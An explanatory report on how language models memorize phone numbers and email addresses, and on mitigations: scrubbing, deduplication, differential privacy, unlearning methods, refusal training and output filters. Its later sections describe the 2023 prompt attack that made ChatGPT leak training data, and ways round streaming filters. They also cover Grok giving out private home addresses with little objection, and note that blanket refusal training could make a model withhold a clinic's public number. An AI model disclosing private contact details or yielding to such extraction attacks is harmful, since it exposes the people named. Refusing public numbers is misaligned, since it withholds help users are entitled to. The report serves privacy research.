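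The first model had already assigned a fairly high probability to the newly exposed addresses. Greedy decoding shows only the most probable continuation of each prompt, so if Brackenmoor's address is the most probable after some snippet and a colleague's comes next, the test finds only hers. Once she has hers deleted, the colleague's may take its place. On this reading, deletion makes the colleague's address appear in answers where it didn't before, without making the model memorize it any better.

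The final count of zero is also limited to one set of prompts and to greedy decoding. In the same study, random sampling extracted up to 800 times as many addresses, and commercial chatbots normally use some form of random sampling.

The experiments on adding and deleting addresses seem to conflict, probably because they differ in how many addresses were missing. When half were missing from the start, the model revealed far fewer of the others. When the researchers deleted only a few, the model could reveal fewer addresses in total but start revealing some that it hadn't before. If scale does explain the difference, removing addresses in bulk partly protects even the people whose addresses the software misses, while honouring removal requests one at a time can shift the exposure to someone else.

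### From fine-tuning to training on the whole web

These results apply most directly to a company that fine-tunes a model on its own emails or customer records. Luo and colleagues left fine-tuning out of their study because its risks depend heavily on which data a company adds and how it uses the model.

Initial training on web pages differs from these experiments in several ways. Borkar and colleagues used a small collection, and in the experiment on adding addresses they trained each model on it three times just before the test. In a training run on trillions of tokens, an address that appears only once may appear long before the test, and Wei and colleagues found that models did not retain text planted only in the first quarter of training. A web collection at that scale also mentions so many people called Tilda that a few more pages about them would have little effect, and deleting one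 address from 12 million would have even less.

Borkar and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on ordinary text could bring out details from a model's initial training, which would worry any developer whose customers can fine-tune a model. But they have not shown this directly, because all the email addresses they tracked were introduced during fine-tuning. They repeated part of the work with Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2B and saw similar patterns, so the results are unlikely to be specific to GPT-2. They did not test phone numbers, which have much less in common with one another than email addresses do. Two numbers may share an area code, but learning the last four digits of one does not help a model produce those of the other.

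### Removing copies

Models are far more likely to memorize details that appear many times than rare ones, so developers can also reduce memorization by removing copies. Most already do this to save computation. For *Olmo 3*, the developers cut 38.7 billion web documents to 9.7 billion. They first deleted exact copies, then near-copies such as the same article under a different header, and finally repeated stretches of text within the remaining pages.

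That last step applies only to stretches of at least 500 bytes, or roughly 80 words. Brackenmoor's email signature is much shorter, so if it appears at the bottom of 300 different letters in the county's planning archive, all 300 copies can stay. The developers then repeat the pages they consider best, up to a limit of roughly four to seven times depending on the category of data, which adds copies of any contact details on those pages.

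Removing copies therefore doesn't guarantee that a particular phone number is protected. It does remove the copies made when several crawls save the same page, which are probably the most common kind. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* adds that approximate copies can also cause memorization. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that how often a personal detail appeared poorly predicted whether a fine-tuned model memorized it, so removing copies may help less during fine-tuning.

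### Training with a mathematical guarantee

Differential privacy does provide a guarantee, and it doesn't depend on recognising contact details. It limits how much any one piece of training data can change the finished model. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) gives the standard definition. Take two collections, D₁ and D₂, that differ in a single item. A training procedure M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

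Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + δ.

In differential privacy, a smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection, and δ (delta) allows a small chance that the protection fails. The training software calculates how each item would change the model's weights, caps the size of that change and adds random noise to the total. A string that appears once then has too little influence to stand out from the noise, while grammar and common facts appear often enough for the model to learn them.

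Google trained *VaultGemma*, a model with a billion weights, this way from the beginning, with ε at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The privacy guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to each person or phone number. A sequence may be part of a page or several short pages joined together.

Suppose someone knows all but the last four digits of Brackenmoor's number, and a model trained without it would guess them correctly one time in 10,000. With ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so training on one sequence that contains her number can raise the chance to at most 7.4 in 10,000. If three sequences contain it, the factor is e⁶, or about 400, and the limit rises to about 4 percent. With five sequences, the limit is above 100 percent, so it provides no protection. The number appears on three pages in this example, and Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times,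 counting each copy separately.

These are upper limits, and the model did better in practice. Google tested about a million training passages by giving the model 50 tokens of each and comparing the next 50 it generated with the original. Google found no memorization, even when allowing for small differences, whereas every earlier Gemma model had memorized some passages. However, a test of 50-token passages could miss a phone number that the model reproduces within different text.

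Private training makes models much less capable. VaultGemma, which was trained this way, answered 11 percent of the questions in TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 40 percent for Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size with ordinary training. On a set of easy science questions, VaultGemma scored 52 percent and Gemma 3 1B scored 71 percent. Some of the gap comes from Gemma 3's newer design, since VaultGemma uses the older Gemma 2 approach. Google compares VaultGemma's usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. Private training has, however, become practical at this scale. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) reported that its software for training a small model privately ran 10 to 100 times slower than normal training.

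Better engineering cannot completely prevent the loss of general knowledge, because differential privacy suppresses rare strings whether or not they are private. It suppresses a village clinic's phone number that appears on two pages just as it does a private mobile number.

### Useful numbers and live search

Pattern-based scrubbing removes useful phone numbers along with private ones. Models best memorize the details that appear most often in the training data, and many of these belong to organisations that want people to call. Among private individuals, scrubbing most helps those whose details have spread widely, for instance through people-search sites or years of archived email signatures.

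Removing a clinic's phone number from the training data matters little if the chatbot can look it up on the clinic's current website. A model running offline on a laptop can't do that, but even if the number had been left in its training data, it might give the user an outdated or invented one.

Removing contact details from training data has no effect on what a chatbot finds through live search. In an interview with ti&m, a Swiss technology company, the Apertus team says that modern AI systems rely on web searches and other tools for up-to-date information. A developer could run the same detector on the pages a chatbot fetches, but a detector that can't tell public numbers from private ones would also hide a clinic's number from a patient who asked for it.

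## Experiments with unlearning contact details after training

Developers can scrub a phone number from the data before training a model, but removing it from the weights afterwards requires unlearning. Only exact unlearning, which means retraining without the number, guarantees that the number has no influence on the weights.

### What retraining achieves

Let D be the training data and F the forget set, the part of the data to remove. Unlearning is exact if the models it produces follow the same probability distribution as models trained from scratch on D without F. The definition compares distributions because training involves random choices, so two runs on the same data end with different weights. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, define approximate unlearning by how much difference remains:

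Dist(unlearned model, model trained without F) ≤ τ.

Dist can measure differences in weights or in answers, and τ is the largest difference that the developer accepts.

Even a retrained model may give the deleted detail. As Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, explain, retraining takes away only what the model gained from the forget set, and the model can still work out some answers from the rest of the data. They use a score that separates the two:

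memorization score = Pr[correct after training with the detail] − Pr[correct after training without it].

Suppose a model gives the phone number of Tilda Brackenmoor, the invented planning officer, 66 percent of the time, but would guess it only once in 10,000 attempts if it had never trained on it. The score is almost 0.66, and retraining solves the problem. Suppose the model also gives her email address 95 percent of the time. A retrained model might still get it right 80 percent of the time, because her colleagues' addresses reveal the county's naming pattern. The score is 0.15, and retraining does little to keep her address private.

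Retraining also takes a great deal of computation. *UnPII* (Jeon, Kwon and Koo, 2026) puts the original training of Llama 2 7B at 184,320 GPU hours, or 21 years on a single GPU. The paper's approximate unlearning runs took about ten minutes on one GPU. SISA reduces the computation needed for retraining by splitting the data into separate parts and retraining only on those that contained the deleted data. Jeon and colleagues consider this impractical for large language models, and a number that appears on three web pages could be in three parts, all of which would need retraining. Retraining can also expose other people's addresses, as Borkar and colleagues found when they fine-tuned GPT-2 XL.

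### Lowering the probability of one answer

Most approximate methods continue training the existing model for a short time. The developer prepares a forget set of prompts paired with the details to remove, and a retain set of prompts whose answers should stay the same. The software then adjusts the weights θ to reduce

L(θ) = L_f(θ) + α × L_r(θ).

L_f falls as the answers in the forget set become less probable. L_r is the ordinary training loss on the retain set, so it rises if the model gets worse at the answers in that set. The developer chooses α to set how much the retain set counts.

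The simplest choice for L_f is the logarithm of the probability of the unwanted answer, which is the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed. This method is called gradient ascent. If the model gives each of the four tokens in Brackenmoor's number a probability of 0.9, L_f is 4 × ln 0.9, or −0.42. At 0.001 per token, it is −27.6. Because L_f has no lower limit, training can keep lowering it long after the number has stopped appearing, and each update may damage something else in the model.

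Negative preference optimization (NPO) avoids this with a loss that levels off. Written in terms of the original model's probability p₀ and the current probability p, it is

L_f = (2/β) × log[1 + (p/p₀)^β],

where β controls how quickly the pressure fades. As p approaches zero, so does the loss, and the updates become small. A later version, SimNPO, drops the comparison with the original model and averages over the tokens of the answer, so that long and short answers get similar treatment.

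None of these losses specifies what the model should write instead. If the correct digits become less probable, other digits become more probable, and the model may generate a number that belongs to someone else. Direct preference optimization (DPO) supplies a preferred answer, which Jeon and colleagues set to "I don't know." This makes the model less likely to give out a stranger's number, but it is close to training a refusal, and the original number may well stay in the weights.

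UnPII gives riskier details more weight during unlearning. It assigns each record a risk index R between 0 and 1, based on factors such as how easily the detail identifies someone and how hard it is to change, and multiplies the loss by 1 + R. A record with an index of 0.9 therefore counts almost twice as much as one with an index near zero. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 1,700 synthetic records and unlearned 17, 85 or 170 of them with gradient ascent, NPO and DPO. The weighting improved their combined score by up to 5 percent but increased the running time by 27.5 percent on average. It made the result worse in one setting, gradient ascent with 85 records.

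Part of that score is unsuited to deletion requests, because it rises when the model also stops giving personal details that were in the training data but not in the forget set. This makes sense for a company that wants its model to stop disclosing personal details altogether. But if Brackenmoor asks for her number to be removed, the model should still give the clinic's number. The weighting is also of little use to her, because it sets priorities among several records and she is asking about one.

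### Editing the weights that hold a fact

Other methods first look for the weights that produce a detail, then change them. Much of this work treats the network's feed-forward blocks as a memory that links keys to values. The key is the pattern of internal activity that a prompt such as "Tilda Brackenmoor, Planning, 555-" produces. The value is the block's output, which makes "014" more likely as the next token.

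If a block's output matrix W turns keys into values, the developer can calculate a change to W directly, without further training. Let the columns of K* be the keys for the details to remove, and the columns of V* the new values they should lead to. K₀ contains keys from ordinary text. The change is

Δ = (V* − WK*) K*ᵀ (K₀K₀ᵀ + K*K*ᵀ)⁻¹.

The first bracket is the difference between the wanted and current values. The last bracket limits how much the change disturbs the values for ordinary text.

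In *Private Memorization Editing* (PME), Ruzzetti, Xompero and colleagues (2025) collected 3,333 real email addresses and 4,503 real phone numbers from the Pile and found which ones three models completed when given the preceding text. PME estimates how much each layer contributes to the completion and spreads the edit across all layers in proportion. The edited model should then write a placeholder instead of the address or number.

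With 200-token prompts, the edit reduced the number of email addresses completed from 179 to 0 for GPT-Neo 1.3B and from 286 to 1 for GPT-Neo 2.7B, the two smaller models. Completed phone numbers fell from 34 to 1 for the 1.3B model and from 74 to 2 for the 2.7B model. The next table shows how many details the largest model, GPT-J, completed before and after treatment with PME and three other methods.

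| GPT-J 6B | Before | PME | MEMIT | DeMem | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses, 50-token prompt | 353 | 1 | 1 | 25 | 313 |
| Email addresses, 200-token prompt | 537 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 7 |
| Phone numbers, 50-token prompt | 99 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 99 |
| Phone numbers, 200-token prompt | 161 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

The GRACE column shows that testing an unlearning method only on the prompts it received can overstate its success. Every method received the 200-token prompts, and GRACE stopped nearly all completions of those same prompts. When the researchers shortened the prompts to 50 tokens, almost all the completions returned.

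In this study, MEMIT, an earlier editing method, removed as much as PME but had more side effects. After the phone number edits, the similarity between GPT-J's continuations of book passages and the original model's was 0.95 out of 1 with PME and 0.86 with MEMIT. When the researchers used PME to edit email addresses, phone numbers and web addresses together, the number of correct completions across three prompt lengths fell from 2,179 to 5. (The study gives the starting total as 2,655, but appears to count one figure twice.) In association tests, correct answers fell from 114 to none. PME did not expose any new details from the collection, unlike the retraining in Borkar and colleagues' experiments.

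These are the most encouraging results on real phone numbers, but the verbatim completion tests were easy for PME because each 50-token prompt was the end of a 200-token prompt that PME had used for the edit. Ruzzetti and colleagues leave repeated queries for the same detail to future work, and in their main experiments they did not check whether later training brings the numbers back.

### LACUNA: details stored in known weights

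An edit can stop a model from writing a number without changing the weights that store it. Researchers usually can't check whether this has happened, because they don't know which weights store which fact. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) solved this problem by choosing in advance which weights would store the facts.

The researchers took two open models, OLMo 2 1B and OLMo 3 7B, and invented 1,200 people with phone numbers, email addresses and other details. They split the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5 percent of the eligible weights. They then continued training the models on a mixture of ordinary text, web-style pages about the invented people, and questions and answers about them. Text about someone in a group updated only that group's weights, while ordinary text updated all the weights. When each group had only 1 or 2 percent of the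 weights, the models memorized too few details to be useful.

The researchers kept only people whose details the models gave correctly when asked. For each of four types of detail, they chose 100 people to forget and 100 to retain, always from different groups. They tested three methods. SimNPO changes whatever weights reduce its loss. MemFlex uses gradients to pick out the parts of the network where the forget and retain sets differ. AlphaEdit changes selected feed-forward blocks and is designed to preserve other facts. For comparison, they built OracleGrad, which uses plain gradient ascent with a retain term but can change only the weights that store the forget groups' details.

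The next table shows the percentage of tokens in the supposedly forgotten details that the models still predicted correctly when given the true tokens before each one. Lower is better.

| Method | Model | Email address | Phone number | Birth city | Driver's licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 1B | 63.2 | 39.4 | 56.6 | 64.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 7B | 37.1 | 29.5 | 46.5 | 14.3 |
| MemFlex | 1B | 36.8 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
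| MemFlex | 7B | 1.6 | 9.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| SimNPO | 1B | 17.7 | 1.7 | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| SimNPO | 7B | 9.8 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 0.6 |
| OracleGrad | 1B | 1.6 | 6.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| OracleGrad | 7B | 1.6 | 11.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

On phone numbers, SimNPO did best on the 7B model and came just behind MemFlex on the 1B model, ahead of even OracleGrad on both. But the side effects look very different. The following table shows how well the models in the same runs kept the details they were supposed to retain, and how their scores changed on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

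| Method | Model | Retained tokens still correct | Probability of retained answers | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 1B | 68.3% | 4.6% | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 7B | 70.9% | 1.7% | +0.1 |
| MemFlex | 1B | 98.8% | 0.8% | −1.9 |
| MemFlex | 7B | 100% | 0.0% | +0.2 |
| SimNPO | 1B | 100% | 100% | −2.6 |
| SimNPO | 7B | 100% | 100% | −30.8 |
| OracleGrad | 1B | 100% | 99.8% | −0.9 |
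| OracleGrad | 7B | 100% | 99.8% | −0.4 |

SimNPO lowered the 7B model's MMLU score by 31 points, and by 25 to 29 points in the runs for the other three types of detail. No developer would release a model this damaged to remove 100 phone numbers. MemFlex reduced the probability of the whole answer to almost nothing for the retained details, so a chatbot that samples its words at random would rarely give it. The method seems to preserve these details if one checks only whether the correct token is still the most probable.

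To test whether the methods had changed the right weights, the researchers calculated how often a random weight from the forget groups showed stronger signs of change than a random weight from elsewhere. Chance would produce a score of 0.5. They tried several measures of change and used the best score for each method. AlphaEdit and MemFlex scored 0.50, SimNPO 0.51 to 0.52, and OracleGrad 0.91 or slightly more. OracleGrad's score is high by design. The other scores mean that those methods stopped the details from appearing in answers but were hardly more likely to change the weights that stored them than other weights.

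Boglioni and colleagues then tried to recover the details. They briefly trained each unlearned model to answer questions about other invented people whose details it had memorized, leaving out the forgotten details, and then tried 200 times to extract each forgotten detail. Large shares of the email addresses in the forget set came back after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, a smaller share after SimNPO and the smallest after OracleGrad. The researchers conclude that changing the right weights makes unlearning more robust.

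The evidence for this is good for email addresses but weaker for phone numbers. On numerical details, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad, and the 7B model revealed no phone numbers after unlearning with MemFlex. SimNPO and OracleGrad also use different losses, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of choosing the right weights. To isolate it, researchers would have to run OracleGrad's loss twice, once updating every weight and once updating only the right ones.

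A real request would also be harder than this test. In preliminary trials, some methods worked poorly when the forget and retain sets contained the same type of detail, so the researchers always used different types. The models never had to forget one set of phone numbers while keeping another, which is what a developer would need a model to do for Brackenmoor.

Boglioni and colleagues suggest that developers could confine sensitive data to particular weights from the start. That would make later removal easier, but developers would first have to recognise the contact details in the training data. If they can do that, they could scrub the details instead, unless they want to keep them until someone objects.

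### Traces in the model's internal states

LACUNA can test only models that researchers have specially trained. Other audits look for traces of unlearned data in a model's internal states, the long lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next.

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, trained simple classifiers to tell from the models' internal states whether a text belonged to the forget set. They used TOFU, a common test with invented authors, and measured how much of this information was present both before and after unlearning. The maximum is one bit, since the classifiers answer a yes-or-no question. Across the three models tested, gradient ascent left 0.39 to 0.45 bits, NPO 0.23 to 0.28 and SimNPO 0.13 to 0.16. RMU, which shifts the internal states, left the least of any approximate method, at 0.07 to 0.09 bits.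 Models retrained without the data had only 0.002 or 0.003 bits.

This audit is persuasive because the retrained models show what a model looks like when the information is really absent. Models with more residual information were also easier to attack by fine-tuning, with correlations between 0.60 and 0.71. But the classifiers detect only whether text was in the forget set, so a trace could reveal that the developer had unlearned Brackenmoor's record without revealing any of her number.

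In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the actual answers from unlearned models. They trained a small decoder on the internal states at each layer, using 80 percent of the forget set, and tested it on the rest. In one example, three unlearned models gave wrong years when asked about a news story, but decoders four layers from the end still produced the right one. The researchers also prove that this can happen. The last step of a model turns its internal state into a score for each token, and unlearning can make that step ignore the part of the state that carries the answer while leaving the state itself unchanged.

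Their decoders may overstate how much information remains after unlearning. TOFU's forget set contains 400 questions covering 20 authors, so a decoder could learn facts about an author from the training questions and use them to answer the test questions. Without running the same decoders on a model retrained without the forget set, one can't tell how much they recovered from the unlearned model and how much they learned from the training questions.

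Repeated sampling is stronger evidence because it requires no access to the model's internal states. In single answers about the invented authors, unlearning cut the leakage score from 26.7 to between 13.0 and 22.4. When Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each question, the score was 84.3 before unlearning and between 73.7 and 96.7 afterwards. Unlearning therefore gave little protection against anyone willing to ask 64 times.

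They also trained unlearned models further on a small part of the forgotten material. On a set of news articles, NPO had cut the overlap with the original text from 56.3 to 0.3, but this training raised it to 41.5. Their own method, PARS, which also trains the model to defeat the decoders, limited the rebound to 26.8. Some of the rebound may be new learning, because the extra training, unlike the attack in LACUNA, used forgotten text.

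None of these three experiments used phone numbers. Whether someone can exploit the traces depends on their access to the model. Anyone who downloads an open model can read its internal states and train it further, while someone who only types questions into a chatbot can't read those states.

### Removing data and preventing an answer

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, argue that unlearning research confuses removing the influence of certain training data with suppressing certain content in the output. Achieving one doesn't guarantee the other. A developer can delete every picture of Spiderman from the training data and still get a model that draws something very like him, because it can combine what it learned from other pictures. An output filter can block the drawing without changing the model's weights.

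This argument applies less well to phone numbers than to Spiderman. A program can search for a number as an exact string, and general knowledge doesn't help a model produce its last four digits. Exact unlearning therefore comes close to preventing recall of a phone number, provided the developer finds every copy. It is much less effective for an email address that follows a pattern, and it has no effect on live search. Much of the LACUNA result shows the opposite problem, in which methods suppressed a detail without removing it.

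Later papers accept the distinction but disagree about what to call it. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve "unlearning" for methods that aim to match a retrained model. Triantafillou and colleagues, whose lead author also worked on the 2024 paper, call that "untraining" and want to reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour. These proposals give the word nearly opposite meanings, so people can't know much from a developer's promise to "unlearn" their number until the developer explains how it will check the result. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), also sorts methods by whether they aim to remove knowledge or only suppress its effects.

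### One request to remove one number

Suppose Brackenmoor asks a developer to remove her number, 555-0142, from its model. The developer first needs to check whether the model has memorized it. The developer can search the training data for the number in every common format, which should turn up the county's staff page, the conference programme and the forum thread. It can then run verbatim completion tests with the text from each page and association tests with her name, sampling many answers each time. If the model gives her number no higher probability than similar numbers that were never in the data, there is nothing to unlearn, and the chatbot probably found it by live search.

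If the model has memorized the number, the developer builds a forget set from the three pages and from questions about how to reach her. The loss should count only the tokens of her number, or the model may also forget her name and job. The retain set should include her colleagues' numbers as well as general text. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) recommends testing such closely related material separately, since averaging its results with those for unrelated text can hide damage.

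The staff page also lists a fax number, 555-0143, which the county wants to keep. It has the same first six digits, so the developer can make only the last digit of the phone number improbable without harming the fax number too. Suppose the original model gives "2" a probability of 0.9 after "Tilda Brackenmoor, Planning, 555-014", and gradient ascent cuts this to 0.001. The other nine digits now have a probability of about 0.11 each. Anyone who can see these probabilities, as users of open models can, will notice that "2" is far less likely than the other digits and guess that the developer removed it.

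A model that had never trained on her line might give each possible digit about a one in ten chance. That is the right target if the aim is to match a retrained model, but a chatbot that gets this far into the number would still write her real one one time in ten. If she wants the calls to stop, the developer will have to add an output filter that blocks the number.

Brackenmoor will also want evidence that the developer has done what it promised. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose comparing how much the probability of the requested data fell with how much the probability of the retained data changed. They tested whether eleven unlearning methods provided such evidence, hid the removal from outsiders, removed the requested data and preserved the rest. None did all four. Their own method drafts each answer with the original model and rejects drafts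 that the comparison flags. It scores well, but the developer keeps running a model that still contains the number, so the method works more like an output filter than a removal.

A model that passes an unlearning test may later reveal the contact details again. Ataee and Triantafillou list studies in which forgotten material came back after fine-tuning on harmless data, after a single training step, or after the weights were compressed to save memory. The developer should therefore repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, but it can't fix copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. Ren and colleagues list a steady stream of unlearning requests as an unsolved practical problem, and each request means another change to the weights.

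The number can also return if the county's staff page stays online, because the next crawl will collect it again and the next model may memorize it. To prevent that, the developer has to check every new training collection for 555-0142, so it must keep a record of the number Brackenmoor asked it to remove, even if only in scrambled form.

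## Tests of commercial chatbots: refusals, filters and extraction

Refusals and output filters affect a chatbot's answers but not its weights. Outsiders can test them by asking a chatbot for someone's phone number. Interpreting a refusal is harder, because the model may or may not have memorized the number.

### What developers' rules require

OpenAI has the most detailed public rule on contact details, in its Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Under the edition of 27 October 2025, the model should decline requests for people's private details, even those anyone can find on the web (OpenAI, 2025). What counts as private depends partly on context. For public figures, the model should provide information that is generally public and unlikely to do harm. Neither users nor businesses that build products on the model can switch the rule off.

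In OpenAI's examples, when a user in Toronto asks for the mayor's phone number and email address, the model should give those of the mayor's office. If the user then asks for the mayor's personal mobile number, the model should decline and offer the office line again. It should also list estate agents in Plano, Texas, with their contact details, presumably because they publish these to get customers. OpenAI counts refusing to provide the mayor's office number or the estate agents' details as a violation.

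In another example, a user wants the email addresses, home addresses, phone numbers and credit card details of everyone who works at a company called Acme. The model should withhold the home addresses, phone numbers and credit card details, and suggest another way to start a business conversation. The sample answer doesn't mention the email addresses, so it's unclear whether the model should withhold those too. OpenAI rejects a bare refusal here too. It also rejects a plan to guess each employee's email address from a naming pattern, see which messages bounce, and look up home addresses. The rule therefore seems to cover addresses that a model constructs as well as those it recalls, although the example doesn't settle whether guessing a work address would be wrong without the home address lookup.

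There is an exception for details that the user supplies. Someone who uploads an alumni directory can have the model turn the names and phone numbers into a spreadsheet. But the model is not allowed to follow a link to fetch details it would otherwise withhold. If a user provides only a link to an old forum thread and asks for a summary, the model should apparently leave out the phone number of someone selling a bicycle there. This seems stricter than preventing harm requires, since the user can open the link and read the number.

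OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the old and new editions similar in philosophy and practice, so the 2025 privacy rule is still a reasonable guide to the company's intentions, even if its wording has changed. He thinks it is a bad change that the description of the highest-ranking rules now puts more emphasis on not exposing private personal information and less on preventing physical harm. For home addresses, the two aims largely overlap, since the main reason to withhold an address is that someone might turn up there.

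Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The older privacy examples have the same problem. Nearly everyone would give out a mayor's office number and withhold her personal one. The case of the forum seller, who published a private number for one purpose years ago, is much harder, and no example resembles it.

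Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, puts more weight on character and judgement than on rules. It includes individual privacy and freedom from undue surveillance in a long list of values for Claude to weigh, but has no specific rule for phone numbers. The use policies of Google and xAI, addressed mainly to users, forbid using the companies' products to violate someone's privacy, but do not specify which phone numbers Gemini or Grok should give out.

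A written rule also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) describes a systematic way to test compliance with such documents, in which test questions are generated from each rule and language models grade the answers. It covered 16 models from six developers and found differences in compliance of up to 20 percent, though that figure covers all rules, not just those on privacy. Its privacy examples come from an earlier edition of OpenAI's rules, in which the right answer to the Acme request was to list well-known employees with any contact information that was "general public knowledge". A model trained on that example might fail a test based on the later version.

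### How developers train a refusal

In an overview of its privacy measures, OpenAI (2025) says it trains its models to reject requests for private or sensitive details, including details that are on the web. It also uses training to discourage them from repeating their training data.

Refusal training usually starts with sample conversations. People write requests and good replies, such as a request for a private mobile number followed by a polite refusal, and the developer trains the model on the replies with the ordinary loss. In the next stage, the model writes its own replies to many requests. Human raters or a grading model score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. A common version adjusts the model to maximise

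average score − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model).

The KL divergence measures how far the model's replies have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the weight of the penalty for that movement. The penalty keeps the model from drifting into strange text that happens to score well, and it also favours small changes. A model that has memorized a phone number and always refuses to give it gets the same score as one that never memorized it, so training can't raise the score by removing the digits.

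Suppose a chatbot refuses 99 percent of requests for the direct line of Tilda Brackenmoor, the invented planning officer. When it does answer, it gives the right number 66 percent of the time. One request then reveals her number with a probability of 0.01 × 0.66, or 0.66 percent. If someone asks 100 times and the answers are independent, the chance of getting the number at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.0066)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.48, or 48 percent.

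Unlearned models can leak just as much under repeated sampling. The developer of a hosted chatbot can watch for a user who asks for the same person's number 100 times, but nobody can do that when an open model runs on the user's own computer.

If every request for a phone number in the refusal training data ends in a refusal, the model may learn to refuse whenever a phone number comes up, even a clinic's. Developers therefore need to train it on pairs of similar requests with different answers. For example, the model should give a mayor's office number but refuse to give her personal one. It will handle new requests better when they closely resemble those pairs.

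### Filters that check the finished answer

An output filter doesn't depend on the model's judgement. The simplest kind compares the finished answer with a list of forbidden strings.

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off with an error message whenever it was about to write one of a handful of names. Several belonged to people it had made false statements about. One was an Australian mayor who, according to ChatGPT, had gone to prison for bribery, when he had in fact helped expose it. Another was an American law professor it had linked to an invented harassment allegation. A third name was a common one, and OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged it by mistake.

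This filter was crude because it blocked the name rather than the false claim. It affected everyone with the same name, and ChatGPT could not finish a letter or CV that contained it. If OpenAI blocked Brackenmoor's name to protect her phone number, residents could no longer ask ChatGPT about her planning decisions. A site's owner could also abuse such a filter by putting a blocked name on a web page to stop ChatGPT from summarising it.

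Blocking the number itself does less damage. The filter should ignore spaces and punctuation, though it may still miss a number written out in words. Chatbots also display their answers while they are still writing them. If the filter acts only when the last digit appears, the user has already seen 555-014 and needs at most ten guesses to find the full number. To prevent this, the software has to hold back the most recent few tokens until it has checked them.

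A list protects only the people on it, so a developer might prefer a trained detector such as OpenAI's Privacy Filter. The detector does badly on phone numbers that appear without context, but chatbot answers normally include some, such as "Her direct line is", so it is better suited to filtering those answers than to cleaning bare staff lists. But masking every phone number it finds would hide the clinic's along with Brackenmoor's. Masking only some numbers would require determining who owns each one and why it is online, which is the same judgement refusal training is meant to teach.

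### Memorized details behind the chat training

The best-known evidence that chat training hides memorized details without removing them is *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, a 2023 study of ChatGPT by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues. Methods that had worked on open models extracted hardly any training text from ChatGPT, which made it look almost free of memorization. The researchers then found an unusual kind of prompt that made it stop responding in chat format and continue text as a model without chat training would. With these prompts, it reproduced training text about 150 times as often as in normal use.

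Researchers extracted more than 10,000 different passages of training data from an OpenAI chatbot for about $200 in fees. OpenAI does not publish its training data, so the researchers confirmed the passages by finding exact copies in about nine terabytes of public web text that they had collected. Around 17 percent of the outputs they examined for personal information contained memorized personal details, including phone numbers and email addresses.

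That 17 percent is a rate among outputs from an attack, not among answers to ordinary questions. The researchers also couldn't control whose details came out, so the method would have been a poor way to find one person's number. OpenAI later blocked this kind of prompt and has replaced the model many times. The researchers warned that blocking one prompt doesn't fix the underlying weakness, because the training text is still in the weights and another prompt may extract it.

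The study also shows that a chatbot's refusal to give a phone number is good evidence of what most users will see, but almost no evidence of whether the model has memorized the number. Before the researchers found their prompt, all the evidence from ordinary use suggested that ChatGPT had memorized very little.

### What developers report about their own models

Developers could measure memorization in their commercial models far better than outsiders, because they have the training data, but they publish little about the results. OpenAI's system cards, the reports that accompany its models, describe filtering to reduce the amount of personal information in the training data, but they generally don't give the rate at which the finished model reproduces what remains.

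OpenAI also says in its overview that it excludes websites that mainly compile personal data, removes duplicates and masks personal details before training. If these steps work well, its models should rarely recall an address from a people-search site, though a chatbot can still open such a site during a live search.

Google has reported more about its open models. For Gemma 3, released in 2025, it prompted the model with openings of passages from the training data, then used software to check the continuations that matched the originals for personal information. The software found none. This is encouraging, but the test has the same weakness as the one for VaultGemma, because a model might reproduce a phone number without the text around it. Detection software also misses some details. The result suggests that the model reproduces personal information too rarely for it to show up in that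 sample. It doesn't apply to Gemini, which is a different model and can search the web.

### What journalists and researchers got chatbots to give out

Grok had the clearest failure in an outside test. In December 2025, Futurism reported that its writers had asked Grok for the addresses of 33 people who were not public figures. Sherman writes that it gave correct and current home addresses for at least 10 of them, and work addresses for four others. The requests contained little more than a name, and Grok rarely objected.

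Ten out of 33 is 30 percent, but with a sample this small, the true rate for similar people could be anywhere from about 17 to 47 percent. The rate for people in general could be quite different, because the writers needed names whose addresses they could check. Still, no plausible error would make the result reassuring. Since Grok cited a data broker for at least some of the addresses, much of this information came from live search. Grok failed to refuse, and xAI could not have prevented that by removing those addresses from the training data.

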